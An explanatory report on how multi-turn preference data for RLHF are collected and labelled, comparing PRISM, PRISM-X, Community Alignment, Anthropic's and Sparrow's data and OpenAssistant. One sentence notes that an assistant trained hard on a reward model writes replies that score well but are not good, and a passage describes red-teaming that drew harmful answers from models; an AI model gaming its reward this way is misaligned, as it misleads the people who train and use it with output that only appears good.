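# Ranking Replies at Every Turn in Conversational Preference Data

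## Where replies branch in multi-turn preference data

Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same request a person judged better. Developers of AI assistants train on thousands of these judgments, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method relies on the observation that people can often recognise a good answer that they would struggle to write themselves or describe in a rule.

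A conversation with five exchanges has five places where the assistant could have replied differently, and whoever builds a preference dataset must decide at which of them to offer alternatives and ask for a judgement. Usually they ask once, at the end. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as normal practice and adds that when people do give preferences on every reply, the conversation traditionally continues from the one they chose. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and pick between two replies at each step, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. More recently, annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), picked a favourite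 from four candidates at each of two to four turns.

### The parts of a conversation

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they have half an hour to cook for a friend who cannot eat nuts, and asks what to make. The assistant could suggest tomato pasta or a vegetable curry. The cook likes the pasta and asks for a dessert to go with it. Now the assistant could suggest baked apples or an almond cake.

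A *reply* is one assistant message that answers a user message, whether a model or a person playing the assistant wrote it. A *turn* is one user message together with the reply or replies to it, so this conversation has two turns, one about dinner and one about dessert. The *history* of a reply is everything in the conversation before it. The history of the pasta suggestion is only the opening request, while the history of the baked apples suggestion also includes the pasta suggestion and the question about dessert.

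*Sibling replies* are alternative replies to the same user message with the same history, and together they form a *sibling set*. Pasta and curry are siblings, and so are baked apples and almond cake. If the cook had chosen the curry and then asked for a dessert in the same words, the replies would form a separate sibling set because the history would be different.

A *preference pair* is two sibling replies, one marked as better than the other. Two siblings give one pair, and a full ranking of four gives six.

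In a *conversation tree*, each message can have several possible next messages. A *thread* is one path through the tree, from the opening prompt to any message. Both terms come from *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023). For example, the opening request followed by the curry reply is a thread, even though nobody answered that reply.

### How comparisons train an assistant

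Developers most often use the comparisons first to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives a reply a numerical score. They commonly take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a single number. Kilcher and colleagues did this, and their model scores the last reply in the thread. During training, the model scores both replies in a pair, each preceded by its conversation history. If the preferred reply does not score clearly higher, the training procedure adjusts the model to widen the gap in its favor. Only the difference between the scores affects training, so scores of 2 and 1 have the same effect as scores of 102 and 101. A score therefore means little except in comparison with the score of a sibling reply.

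The reward model then scores the assistant's new replies in place of human judges, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the assistant's starting point. The score is only a proxy for what people want, and an assistant trained hard enough to maximize it will write replies that score well but are not good.

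Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. It raises the assistant's probability of writing the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the assistant from before training as a reference. Lambert points out that this still amounts to fitting a reward model, which is implicit in the assistant's probabilities.

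On either route, a label is a relative judgement. Even if every reply in a sibling set is wrong, a pair still trains the model towards the less wrong one. The label also doesn't rate the history. When developers train on a late reply, Lambert notes, they mask the earlier turns, so the model takes them in as input but the training adjusts it only on the reply under judgement. Reward models reach much the same result because both replies in a pair share the same history, so the history can't be what separates them. A label that ranks baked apples above almond cake therefore doesn't rate the pasta recipe earlier in the conversation. If that recipe had been terrible, the dessert pair could look exactly the same, and training on it wouldn't steer the assistant away from terrible pasta. In this sense, the pasta reply is *fixed as context*.

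Context still matters a great deal for the reply that does get the label. Almond cake is a bad answer to this cook's dessert question because the cook mentioned the nut allergy one turn earlier. An annotator who saw only the dessert question might well have preferred it.

Models do measurably worse in longer conversations, even when they don't need to remember anything. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) placed requests that make sense on their own at the end of conversations of up to eight user messages on related subjects, then compared each model's answer with the same model's answer to the bare request. A model that earlier turns neither helped nor hurt should win about half of these comparisons. Nine of the ten models won fewer. GPT-5 Chat won 40.2% and GPT-5.2 won 47.6%; only Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, won more than half, at 53.2%. The judge was another language model,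 GPT-4.1. An older GPT-4 model had written the earlier replies, so most of the models were continuing a conversation that a different model had started, which may explain some of the drop. But the requests contained everything the models needed, so this is a different and more basic problem than forgetting something the user said earlier, such as an allergy.

### One conversation in three layouts

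The cooking conversation can enter a dataset in three ways. In the drawing below, an asterisk marks a reply that receives a label.

```
Final-turn data
  dinner question -- pasta -- dessert question --+-- baked apples *

+-- almond cake *

Choose-and-continue collection
  dinner question --+-- pasta * -- dessert question --+-- baked apples *
                    |                                 +-- almond cake *
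                    +-- curry *

Full-tree collection
  dinner question --+-- pasta * -- dessert question --+-- baked apples *
                    |                                 +-- almond cake *
                    +-- curry * -- coconut milk question --+-- cream *

+-- stock *
```

In *final-turn data*, people compare alternatives only at the last reply of a conversation. The dinner turn has the pasta reply but not the curry, and the pasta is fixed as context along with both user messages. Annotators read the whole exchange and judge the two desserts, which yields one preference pair. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) took user messages from logs of real chats, had models write new replies for the middle of each conversation, and asked annotators to judge only the last assistant turn. Because the new replies replace the originals, a user's follow-up may answer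 a reply that is no longer there.

In *choose-and-continue collection*, people judge alternative replies at each turn, and the conversation continues from the preferred one. The cook sees both dinner replies, prefers the pasta, and asks the dessert question beneath it. Once the cook has also chosen between two dessert replies, there are two preference pairs and all four replies are labeled. The pasta reply is a candidate at the dinner turn and fixed context at the dessert turn. The curry reply is labeled the loser, and the conversation never returns to it. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers worked this way, as did the participants in PRISM, a collection of live conversations from people born in 75 countries (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*).

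In *full-tree collection*, several sibling replies can each receive a follow-up, including the less popular ones. Suppose someone also follows up on the curry, asking what to use in place of coconut milk, and gets two replies, cream and stock. The tree now holds three sibling sets and three pairs. Each dinner is a labelled candidate in its own set and fixed context for the turn beneath it. Unlike in choose-and-continue collection, the dinner label doesn't have to determine which reply the conversation continues from, so people can compare pasta with curry before the follow-ups exist or long afterwards. OpenAssistant Conversations, which volunteers built message by message, has this layout.

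In the cooking conversation, the final-turn layout takes five messages to produce one comparison, choose-and-continue takes six for two, and the full tree takes nine for three. The full tree and choose-and-continue both take three messages per comparison, but the full tree grows much faster with depth. If every reply received one follow-up and every follow-up two replies, a conversation five turns deep would need 31 sibling sets as a full tree, against five if it continued only from the winner. Real trees therefore have to stay shallow or leave most branches unfinished. The final-turn layout takes the most messages per comparison, but existing chat logs may supply the histories with almost no extra work.

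*MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the usual preference datasets, including that of Bai and colleagues, for containing mostly single-turn pairs or longer pairs that differ only in the final turn. This is an accurate description of the pairs. In the cooking conversation, the pair at the dinner turn is pasta against curry and the pair at the dessert turn is apples against cake, and the two members of each pair share everything except the last reply. But "final-turn data" refers to how the data was collected, and means that nobody compared alternatives at any earlier point in the conversation. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers gave a judgement at every turn, so their dataset is choose-and-continue.

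Li and colleagues also argue that pairs of this kind carry too little signal about qualities that spread over many turns, such as consistency, and that a reward model should also train on pairs of whole conversations that differ at several turns. Having people compare long conversations is very expensive, so Li and colleagues used models to generate such pairs. Labelling every turn does not provide these comparisons. A choose-and-continue conversation with four labelled turns contains four separate judgements of single replies, but no comparison of the whole conversation with another.

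### What earlier labels could add

The benefits and drawbacks of labelling earlier turns are not obvious, because a developer could assemble a similar set of pairs without labelling any conversation more than once. Single-question comparisons would cover opening turns, and final-turn comparisons with histories of various lengths would cover later ones.

Some of the gain from multi-turn data seems to come from the history alone. Graf and colleagues generated artificial earlier turns and put them before existing requests, keeping each request last so that its preference pair stayed usable. Adding 10,000 of these conversations to the preference training of a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, raised its win rate against its own single-turn answers from 35.0% to 41.2%, even though no annotator had compared replies at the earlier turns.

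Labels at every turn need to offer something beyond that. One possible benefit is that they include judgements of the same replies that later serve as history. Another is that they can record one person's judgements throughout their own conversation. Choose-and-continue collection provides this, but a tree with many authors generally does not.

Besides requiring additional reading, choose-and-continue collection needs models that answer while the annotator waits, and it more or less forces the person who writes the messages to judge the replies too. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, reports it as an open question whether people who judge answers to their own prompts favour the answers that agree with them. Having different people write and judge would guard against that, but then the conversation could hardly continue in real time.

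## How PRISM and similar studies continue from the chosen reply

In PRISM, one participant writes every user message in a conversation and judges the replies as they arrive, and so decides how the conversation continues. Kirk and colleagues needed to link each judgement to a particular person because they wanted to know how people from different countries and backgrounds disagree about what makes a good reply. In November and December 2023, they recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. Before talking to any model, each participant answered a survey about their background, their experience with AI and how they thought an AI model should behave.

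### One conversation, step by step

Participants began each conversation by picking its type. An unguided conversation could be about anything. A values-guided one had to be about something important to the participant, such as work, religion or family, and a controversy-guided one about something that divides people in the participant's community or country. Kirk and colleagues asked for two conversations of each type. Abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up more in controversy-guided conversations, and recipes and travel tips came up more in unguided ones.

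The participant then typed an opening message. The software sent it to four models drawn at random from a pool of 21, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and several small open models, and showed the replies side by side without naming the models. It showed each reply only once it was complete, because only some of the models could deliver text word by word and the difference might have revealed which models they were. When a model failed or took more than 30 seconds, the software did not call a substitute, which would have meant more waiting, so the participant saw fewer than four replies.

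Kirk and colleagues instructed each model to limit its answers to around 50 words and not to mention the limit. They wanted to stop differences in length from swaying people's preferences, and to give participants less to read. The instruction did not work very well, as replies averaged 89 words and longer ones still tended to score higher. A separate hard cap on length cut some replies off, and participants complained about this in their feedback.

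Participants rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but never showed the number, so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation. If two or more models tied for the highest score, the software picked one at random.

From the second turn on, the participant wrote a follow-up and the winning model answered it twice from the same history. The answers differed because Kirk and colleagues ran the models at a non-zero *temperature*, a setting that makes word choice partly random, and raised it where a model's default would have produced near-identical answers. The participant rated both answers with the same kind of slider and wrote again.

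Suppose the cook planning a nut-free dinner had taken part. With invented scores, the first two turns might look like this.

```
dinner question ---+-- model A: curry          71
                   +-- model B: pasta          84  (model B continues)
                   +-- model C: omelette       55
                   +-- model D: no reply within 30 seconds

dessert question --+-- model B: baked apples   88
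                   +-- model B: fruit salad    86
```

The opening judgement decides both which reply and which model the conversation continues with. After that, the cook compares two answers from the same model, which typically get closer scores than answers from different models. PRISM therefore has no comparison between models after the opening turn. However, the winning model always answers a follow-up to its own earlier reply, which avoids the mismatch in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

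Kirk and colleagues state explicitly that the winning model continues the conversation, but they are less explicit about which of its two replies at each later turn is added to the history. It is presumably the higher-scoring one, since the released data flag one reply as chosen at every turn.

Participants had to continue for at least one turn after the opening. Kirk and colleagues asked them to vary the length between two and ten turns so that the conversations would not all be a standard length, and the average was 3.4 turns. Because the conversations took place live, outages could interrupt them. Two denial-of-service attacks hit the interface during the month of collection, and most of the participants they interrupted came back hours or days later to finish.

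After the conversation, participants went back to the opening turn. They rated the winning model on qualities including writing, factual accuracy, helpfulness, creativity, safety and fit with their values, using statements such as "The response was well-written". They then rated how much each quality had mattered when they chose that model over the others. The two sets of ratings were closely correlated, except on safety. Neither correlated well with what participants had said in the survey they cared about.

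Only the last item, an open text box, covered the conversation as a whole. Participants used it to describe what an ideal interaction would have looked like, in 29 words on average. One participant who had wanted help deciding what to cook for dinner wrote that the model should have brought up dietary requirements at the start. Participants could not report a specific fault like this with a slider.

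### Counting the judgements

The finished dataset contains 8,011 conversations. Kirk and colleagues divide them into 27,172 *interactions*, which this report calls turns, and 68,371 *utterances*, each made up of a user message, one reply and its score.

Each conversation has one opening turn, so these totals leave 19,161 later turns. At two replies each, the later turns account for 38,322 of the rated replies, and the other 30,049 belong to opening turns. That is an average of 3.75 replies per opening turn out of a possible four, so failures and time-outs removed about one opening reply in sixteen.

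In PRISM, 56% of the rated replies are therefore one of two samples from a single model. But a full opening set of four replies gives six preference pairs and a later turn gives only one, so opening turns supply more than two-thirds of all possible pairs, counting ties. Someone who trained a reward model on every pair in PRISM would mostly be using first replies, whose only history is the participant's opening message.

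### A slider instead of a ranking

Anthropic's crowdworkers had picked the better of two replies. Kirk and colleagues preferred a slider, partly because scores can be converted into a ranking but not the reverse, so collecting scores would let researchers test whether scores or rankings work better for training reward models. Scores also show how strongly someone feels. The cook above gave the pasta 84 and the curry 71, and the ranking would have been the same if the curry had got 5. Finally, they expected a scale to encourage subjective answers, which suited a study of disagreement.

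They admit that this has drawbacks. Rating a feeling on a scale takes more thought than picking a favourite, and the extra effort adds noise to each person's scores. People also use the scale differently, so one participant's 70 may mean what another's 50 does. This difference hardly matters within a sibling set, because the same person rated all the replies at about the same time. It does matter when researchers pool raw scores from many people. One remedy, which Kirk and colleagues demonstrate, is to rescale each participant's scores by that person's own average and spread.

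The scores also cluster at 1, 50 and 100. A score of 50 could mean that the rater thought the reply was middling or that they never moved the slider.

When Kirk and colleagues later used the scores to rank the 21 models, they set a tie threshold of five points. During the conversations, however, a one-point lead was enough to decide which model continued. Participants could not see the numbers, so some may not have known which reply was ahead.

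Another problem is that the same slider measured participants' opinions and chose the model for the rest of the conversation. A participant who wanted to keep talking to a particular model had to score it highest, whatever they thought of its reply. Kirk and colleagues cannot rule out that some people chose a bad model because an offensive or controversial one was more interesting to talk to, or because they wanted to see whether they could get around its safeguards. They write that, in hindsight, it might have been smarter to make participants rank the replies, to collect both rankings and ratings, or to ask how much money each reply was worth to them.

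### Keeping every model in the conversation

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025, nearly two years after the first study, to compare four models. The first was a generic Llama model. The second was the same model trained with DPO on the pooled PRISM preferences of all participants, and the third had also learned about each participant's own preferences. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its instructions.

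Each trial began much as in PRISM, with one opening message and four replies, and the participant picked a favourite. But the pick had no effect on what happened next. All four conversations stayed open side by side for at least two minutes, and participants decided how much to write in each. At the end they ranked the four conversations, rated them on sliders, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each model.

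The same person's ranking and slider ratings put the same model first in 68.8% of trials. If the same holds for PRISM, a fair number of its conversations would have continued with a different model had the interface asked for a ranking. Disagreement may well have been less common in PRISM, though, because its 21 models differed from one another more than these four did and its participants were judging single short replies.

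On the slider, the individually trained model scored about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's preferences, while the rankings showed no clear difference. This slightly supports Kirk and colleagues' original argument that scores carry information about intensity.

Participants' behaviour matched their stated preferences much less closely. Kirk, Liu and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first after reading the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each one. These measures matched the participant's stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% for a random pick. Some of the mismatch may have a trivial cause, such as people starting with whichever panel was easiest to reach. Still, it gives some support to the worry that the model people want to keep talking to is not always the one they think is best.

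Participants picked the individually trained model in 31.8% of openings, the jointly trained one in 28.5%, the generic one in 22.0% and the one with the written description in 17.7%. The order was the same when they ranked the finished conversations. Individual participants may still have changed their minds, because such changes could cancel out across the group.

The parallel design loses most of what makes choose-and-continue data useful for training. Only the opening turn has sibling replies, because each model has its own history after that. Participants made no further judgements until the end, when they compared whole conversations, which is the kind of data that Li and colleagues wanted.

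### Community Alignment: four replies at every turn

Meta's Community Alignment dataset differs in having more replies at the later turns and only one model writing them. In two waves during 2025, 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India took part in 90,256 conversations. Meta's own Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote all four replies at each turn. It generated them in one go, under an instruction to make them reflect diverse values. At the opening turn, it wrote only three replies this way, and the fourth was an ordinary reply.

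Because a single model writes everything, an annotator's choice can change what the conversation contains but not which model continues it. Four new candidates appear at each of the first four turns, so later judgements cover more alternatives than in PRISM, where annotators always choose between two samples after the first turn.

The researchers supplied the opening message in 62,295 of the 90,256 conversations, using prepared prompts such as requests for help with writing or travel plans. They wanted to see how different people judge the same material, and for 2,582 prompts at least ten annotators judged the same set of replies. PRISM's participants all wrote their own openings, so these overlapped only when several people happened to ask the same thing.

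This kind of overlap stops after the opening turn. Annotators wrote all the later messages themselves and were told to keep the messages in a conversation related. Each annotator's conversation soon diverged from the rest, even if ten others had started from the same prompt.

Conversations ran for two to four turns, and the dataset's 233,319 comparisons average about 2.6 per conversation. Each comparison is one choice among four replies. It gives three preference pairs, with the favourite above each of the others, but leaves the order of the other three unknown. The instructions to annotators mentioned ranking the replies, but the released data record only the favourite. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* lists 27,172 comparisons for PRISM, which is the number of turns in PRISM, although each turn can hold up to four scored replies. The gap between 233,319 and 27,172 is therefore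 a difference in judged turns, and is a poor guide to how many pairs each dataset can supply.

The published procedure for Community Alignment covers who writes each message and which model answers it, but it does not specify which of the four replies becomes part of the history when the annotator writes the next message. The annotator's favourite is probably the one kept, which would make Community Alignment a choose-and-continue collection, but this is an inference from the layout of the task. Bai and colleagues describe this step explicitly for their data.

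Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, turn by turn. In one published example, an annotator preferred a reply for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace. PRISM's participants gave their reasons only after the conversation ended, and those reasons concerned the opening turn, except in the text box. Community Alignment can therefore show why someone preferred a reply at the third turn, which PRISM generally cannot.

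The two projects also handled slow models differently. PRISM dropped any model that took longer than 30 seconds, which kept the conversation moving but lost some replies. Meta's instructions for Community Alignment warned annotators that replies could take a few minutes and asked them to wait for all four. This kept the sets of four nearly complete, but annotators sometimes waited far longer than they would in an ordinary chat. To catch people who clicked through without reading, Meta's researchers included tests during training in which only one reply was relevant to the prompt. They removed more than 350 annotators for failing these or other checks.

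### Earlier versions at Anthropic and DeepMind

Both datasets follow a procedure that AI companies were already using in 2022, when Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers continue each conversation from one of two replies. The crowdworkers could also indicate how strong their preference was, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard comparisons marked with the weakest preference available. They treated all the others as equal wins and losses. The conversation still had to continue from one of the two replies after a discarded comparison, so some turns affected how a conversation went on without adding anything to the dataset.

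The two replies could come from one model or from two. When Bai and colleagues compared two models, both answered at every turn, regardless of which had won the previous turn, so a model might have to continue from the other's reply. PRISM avoids this by keeping the winning model for the rest of the conversation, but as a result it can't compare different models late in a conversation.

Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons on helpfulness in this way, and about 44,000 more in a *red-teaming* exercise, in which crowdworkers tried to get harmful answers out of the models. The crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply at each turn, and the conversation continued from it. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommended that others have people continue from the more beneficial reply.

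DeepMind used a related method for Sparrow, a dialogue model that could search the web for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave raters an unfinished conversation and several possible next messages. The raters picked the best one, and the conversation continued from it. They also gave extra feedback on each reply that came with excerpts from web pages.

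In this task, Sparrow's raters also chose the user's messages from several candidates written by a model, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own. A Sparrow rater could therefore continue a conversation for many turns without writing anything. This may reduce any bias towards answers that agree with the rater's own prompts, but the user's side of the conversation is then a model's imitation of a user.

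Glaese and colleagues collected attacks on the model in a second, separate task. Participants wrote their own messages to try to make Sparrow break one particular rule, such as the rule against threatening statements, and judged once, after the conversation, whether it had. Anthropic's red-teamers had to choose the worse reply to keep an attack going, whereas Sparrow's could attack without ever marking a harmful reply as the better one.

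The table lists what each collection showed people at a turn and what it kept for the next one.

| Collection | Replies per turn | Source of the replies | Form of judgement | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 2 | One model or two | Pick the better, with strength of preference | The picked reply |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | 2 | One model or two | Pick the more harmful, with strength of preference | The picked reply |
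| Sparrow, preference task | Several | Different samples or models | Pick the best | The picked reply; raters also pick the user's message |
| PRISM, opening turn | Up to 4 | Different models, from a pool of 21 | Slider with hidden 1–100 score | The top-rated reply and its model |
| PRISM, later turns | 2 | The winning model | Slider with hidden 1–100 score | The same model, presumably with its higher-rated reply |
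| Community Alignment | 4 | One model | Pick a favourite | Presumably the favourite |
| PRISM-X | 4 at the opening, then 1 from each model | Four models | Pick a favourite at the opening; rank and rate whole conversations at the end | All four conversations |

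## Who writes the competing replies: people, one model or several

Models wrote all the replies in the collections above. In OpenAssistant Conversations, volunteers wrote most of the replies, playing the assistant one message at a time, and other volunteers ranked the sibling replies. The choice of writer matters because a model can learn from a preference pair only about the ways its two replies differ. If the cook planning a nut-free dinner gets two pasta recipes that are identical except for the garlic, the label records a preference about garlic. If one reply is a recipe and the other declines to give cooking advice, any of many differences could explain the label.

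### Replies written by people

More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, and they varied in knowledge, effort and spelling. Kilcher and colleagues told the rankers to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and to rank an admission of ignorance below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Rankers also had to mark down replies that lacked proper warnings or were hard to read because of missing formatting or capital letters.

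Rankings like these give a reward model plenty of clear contrasts, but some of what it learns from them is of little use during reinforcement learning, when it scores only the assistant's own answers. Language models rarely leave out capital letters, so a penalty for sloppy typing does little to separate their replies. Their typical faults, such as fluent accounts of events that never happened, are probably less common in volunteers' replies, so the reward model has been trained on few rankings that put such faults last.

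Kilcher and colleagues got uneven results from this stage. They first trained LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, to reproduce the volunteers' replies through supervised fine-tuning, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

| Test | What it measures | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna Elo | Rating from contests that a language model judges | 979 | 1068 |
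| LM Evaluation Harness | Average over standard language-understanding tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| OpenAI Evals | A mixed set of tests from OpenAI | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Share of short programming problems solved | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 89 points means winning about five contests in eight. Reinforcement learning made the judge noticeably more likely to prefer the model's answers, but it barely changed the model's scores on the two general tests and made it worse at programming. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that drop is about eight problems.

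Kilcher and colleagues followed the recipe of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, but their model's improvement was smaller and less even. They suspect that the source of the replies is part of the reason. OpenAI's labellers had ranked replies written by an early version of InstructGPT, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked one another's. The project was already collecting those rankings to control quality and filter out spam, so it used them for the reward model as well. Kilcher and colleagues planned to test their explanation by ranking their own model's replies. Until someone runs that test, the explanation remains a plausible guess, because the two projects also differed in their labellers, base models and amount of data.

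Rankings of human-written replies can also be used to pick out the best replies for the assistant to imitate, which avoids the mismatch. Kilcher and colleagues trained a version of Falcon-40B, another open model, only on the top-ranked threads and without reinforcement learning. It reached an Elo rating of 1192, the highest in their comparison and above ChatGPT's 1110. But it solved only 9% of the HumanEval problems, against ChatGPT's 72%, so the judge was presumably responding more to manner than to competence. A second Falcon model, trained on a mixture of OpenAssistant and other data, had a lower Elo rating of 1053 but did better on both OpenAI Evals and HumanEval. The two models' training data differed in source as well as selection, so the results don't show how much the rankings contributed.

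It is also uncertain how many of their replies the volunteers wrote themselves. ChatGPT was already popular during the collection, and volunteers earned points when others ranked their replies highly, so they had an incentive to paste in its answers. Kilcher and colleagues forbade this, banned the contributors they caught and deleted their messages. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model". However, volunteers who pasted in answers could remove those phrases, and others might have typed something similar themselves, because the guidelines for risky topics included warning users that a language model can be wrong.

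Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures cannot remove all the ChatGPT text. Some sibling sets may therefore contain one reply by a person and one by ChatGPT, with no label to show which is which. If rankers tended to favour ChatGPT's tidy formatting, the reward model will have learned to give that formatting high scores.

### One model, sampled more than once

Developers can avoid the mismatch by having people compare samples from the assistant they are training, so that the reward model learns from the same kind of text it will later score. But both replies then share the model's knowledge, tone and habits, and they may be so similar that people have little basis for preferring one.

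In PRISM, several models answer the opening message and only the winning model answers the rest, so each conversation contains both kinds of sibling set. Kirk and colleagues found that after the opening turn the average score rose and the gap between the highest and lowest score at a turn shrank. Most participants' opening scores were centred near 50, and a measure of how much of the 100-point scale each person used was above 50. Later scores bunched in a narrow band towards the top. Kirk and colleagues expected this, because by then participants were comparing two similar replies from a model they already liked.

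Some of the shrinkage occurs because later turns have fewer scores. The opening turn has up to four and a later turn has two, and the gap between the best and worst of four scores is normally bigger than the gap between two. If the scores followed a bell curve, going from four to two would shrink the gap to about 55% of its size even if the replies were as varied as before. PRISM's scores don't follow a bell curve, but the effect runs in the same direction. Comparing the average gap between two randomly chosen sibling replies at each turn would remove this effect.

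*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), which reuses the PRISM data, reports that across the whole dataset participants gave the replies they chose an average score of 81.7 and the others 54.1. This difference of about 28 points probably overstates the gap at later turns, because it includes the opening turns, where the contrasts are larger. Also, by PRISM's totals, about 70% of the chosen replies come from later turns, against 47% of the others, and scores at later turns are higher anyway.

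A small gap between scores may be noise from the slider. In 44 cases, a participant received identical replies to one message, usually from closely related models such as Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, and scored each of them. Half of the time the scores were within a point of each other, but the average difference was 5.8 points. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend treating differences below 5 to 10 points as ties. The cook's invented scores of 88 for baked apples and 86 for fruit salad would then count as a tie, and the dessert turn would produce no preference pair. Since scores are closer together at later turns, this rule should discard a larger share of the pairs that come from a single model.

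Similar replies may still give clear labels when people notice a difference. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Visitors called a tie in 44% of contests between versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when they picked a winner, they favoured the stronger of two related models more consistently than expected from the models' results against other opponents. Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7% of its untied contests with the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% expected from their records against the same other models.

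Bakshi and colleagues draw their explanation from older research on choice. People who compare two near-copies judge them on the few details that differ, whereas a choice between very different things depends more on taste. They describe two samples from one model as the closest near-copies there are. But their evidence compares whole models over many prompts. Llama 3 70B is better on average than the smaller Llama 3 model, while two samples from one model have no such lasting difference. It is not yet known whether people's choices between samples are similarly clear-cut.

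### Asking one model for different replies

Ordinary sampling can also miss a whole kind of reply. Some people who tell an assistant they are struggling with a loss might want comfort that draws on their faith, while others might want a secular answer. If every sampled reply is secular, researchers cannot learn from the comparisons who wanted which, however many people take part.

This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which tested how often it happens. Meta's researchers used two scales that summarise differences between people in the World Values Survey, an international survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy. The researchers sampled replies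 from 21 models to everyday requests and used GPT-4o to classify the values each reply expressed. On average, a set of four samples from one model included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time, and at least one survival reply 30% of the time.

Drawing a few more samples would not help much. If each sample independently has the same chance *p* of being traditional, the chance that at least one of four is traditional is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. When that chance is 15%, *p* is about 4%, and it would take about 23 samples to have a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional reply. Raising the temperature did not reliably help either, because more randomness in word choice does not necessarily change the values a reply expresses.

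Meta's researchers therefore turned to *negatively correlated sampling*, in which the presence of one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Ordinary samples are independent, so the model writes each reply without access to the others. The researchers instead had the model write all four in one go, as they later did for Community Alignment, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". Each earlier reply is then part of the text the model is continuing, so it can avoid repeating them. Although the instruction mentioned neither traditional nor survival values, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with at least one survival reply to 53%.

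They then tested whether the extra variety helps in training. They built three datasets from PRISM's opening messages. One used ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B, one used PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and one used negatively correlated samples from the same Llama model. GPT-4o picked the reply that best expressed a target value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the target value better than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

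| Target value | Ordinary samples, one model | PRISM's replies, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

The researchers tried four methods on two Llama models for each of the four values, making 32 combinations. Negatively correlated samples gave the highest figure in 31 of them. The exception used a method that puts examples in the model's instructions and does no training. The size of the gain varied a lot, and for secular-rational values several of the results were only 55% to 57%, presumably because the original models already leaned that way. For traditional and survival values, PRISM's 21 models did better than ordinary samples from one model but much worse than a single model instructed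 to vary its replies.

The same GPT-4o judge labelled the training data and scored the results, and no people took part, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a set of replies but not whether people would like the outcome. The researchers' survey of 15,000 people in five countries gives some reason for caution. Participants chose between one ordinary Llama reply and three that the researchers had picked to express different values. The ordinary reply won 61% of the choices in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% in an even split. Many people evidently find the ordinary answer fine, at least for everyday requests.

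### Replies from several models

Different models produce very different replies for annotators to compare, without special instructions. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) uses a PRISM example in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, replied with just the name Jacob Zuma, who had left office years before. GPT-4 correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa in a full sentence, added that its information might be out of date and suggested checking a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's reply, which was correct but also longer, more polite and more cautious. A reward model cannot learn from this pair which of these differences mattered.

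Training on many pairs helps only if the differences between replies don't keep occurring together, and they often do when the replies come from different models. One model may tend to be right and also to write lists, while another may refuse a lot and write in short paragraphs. PRISM has some direct evidence of such habits. When Kirk and colleagues compared the scores people gave to different models in the same conversation, the scores were mostly only weakly related, but those for OpenAI's GPT models rose and fell together, as did those for Claude 2 and Claude 2.1.

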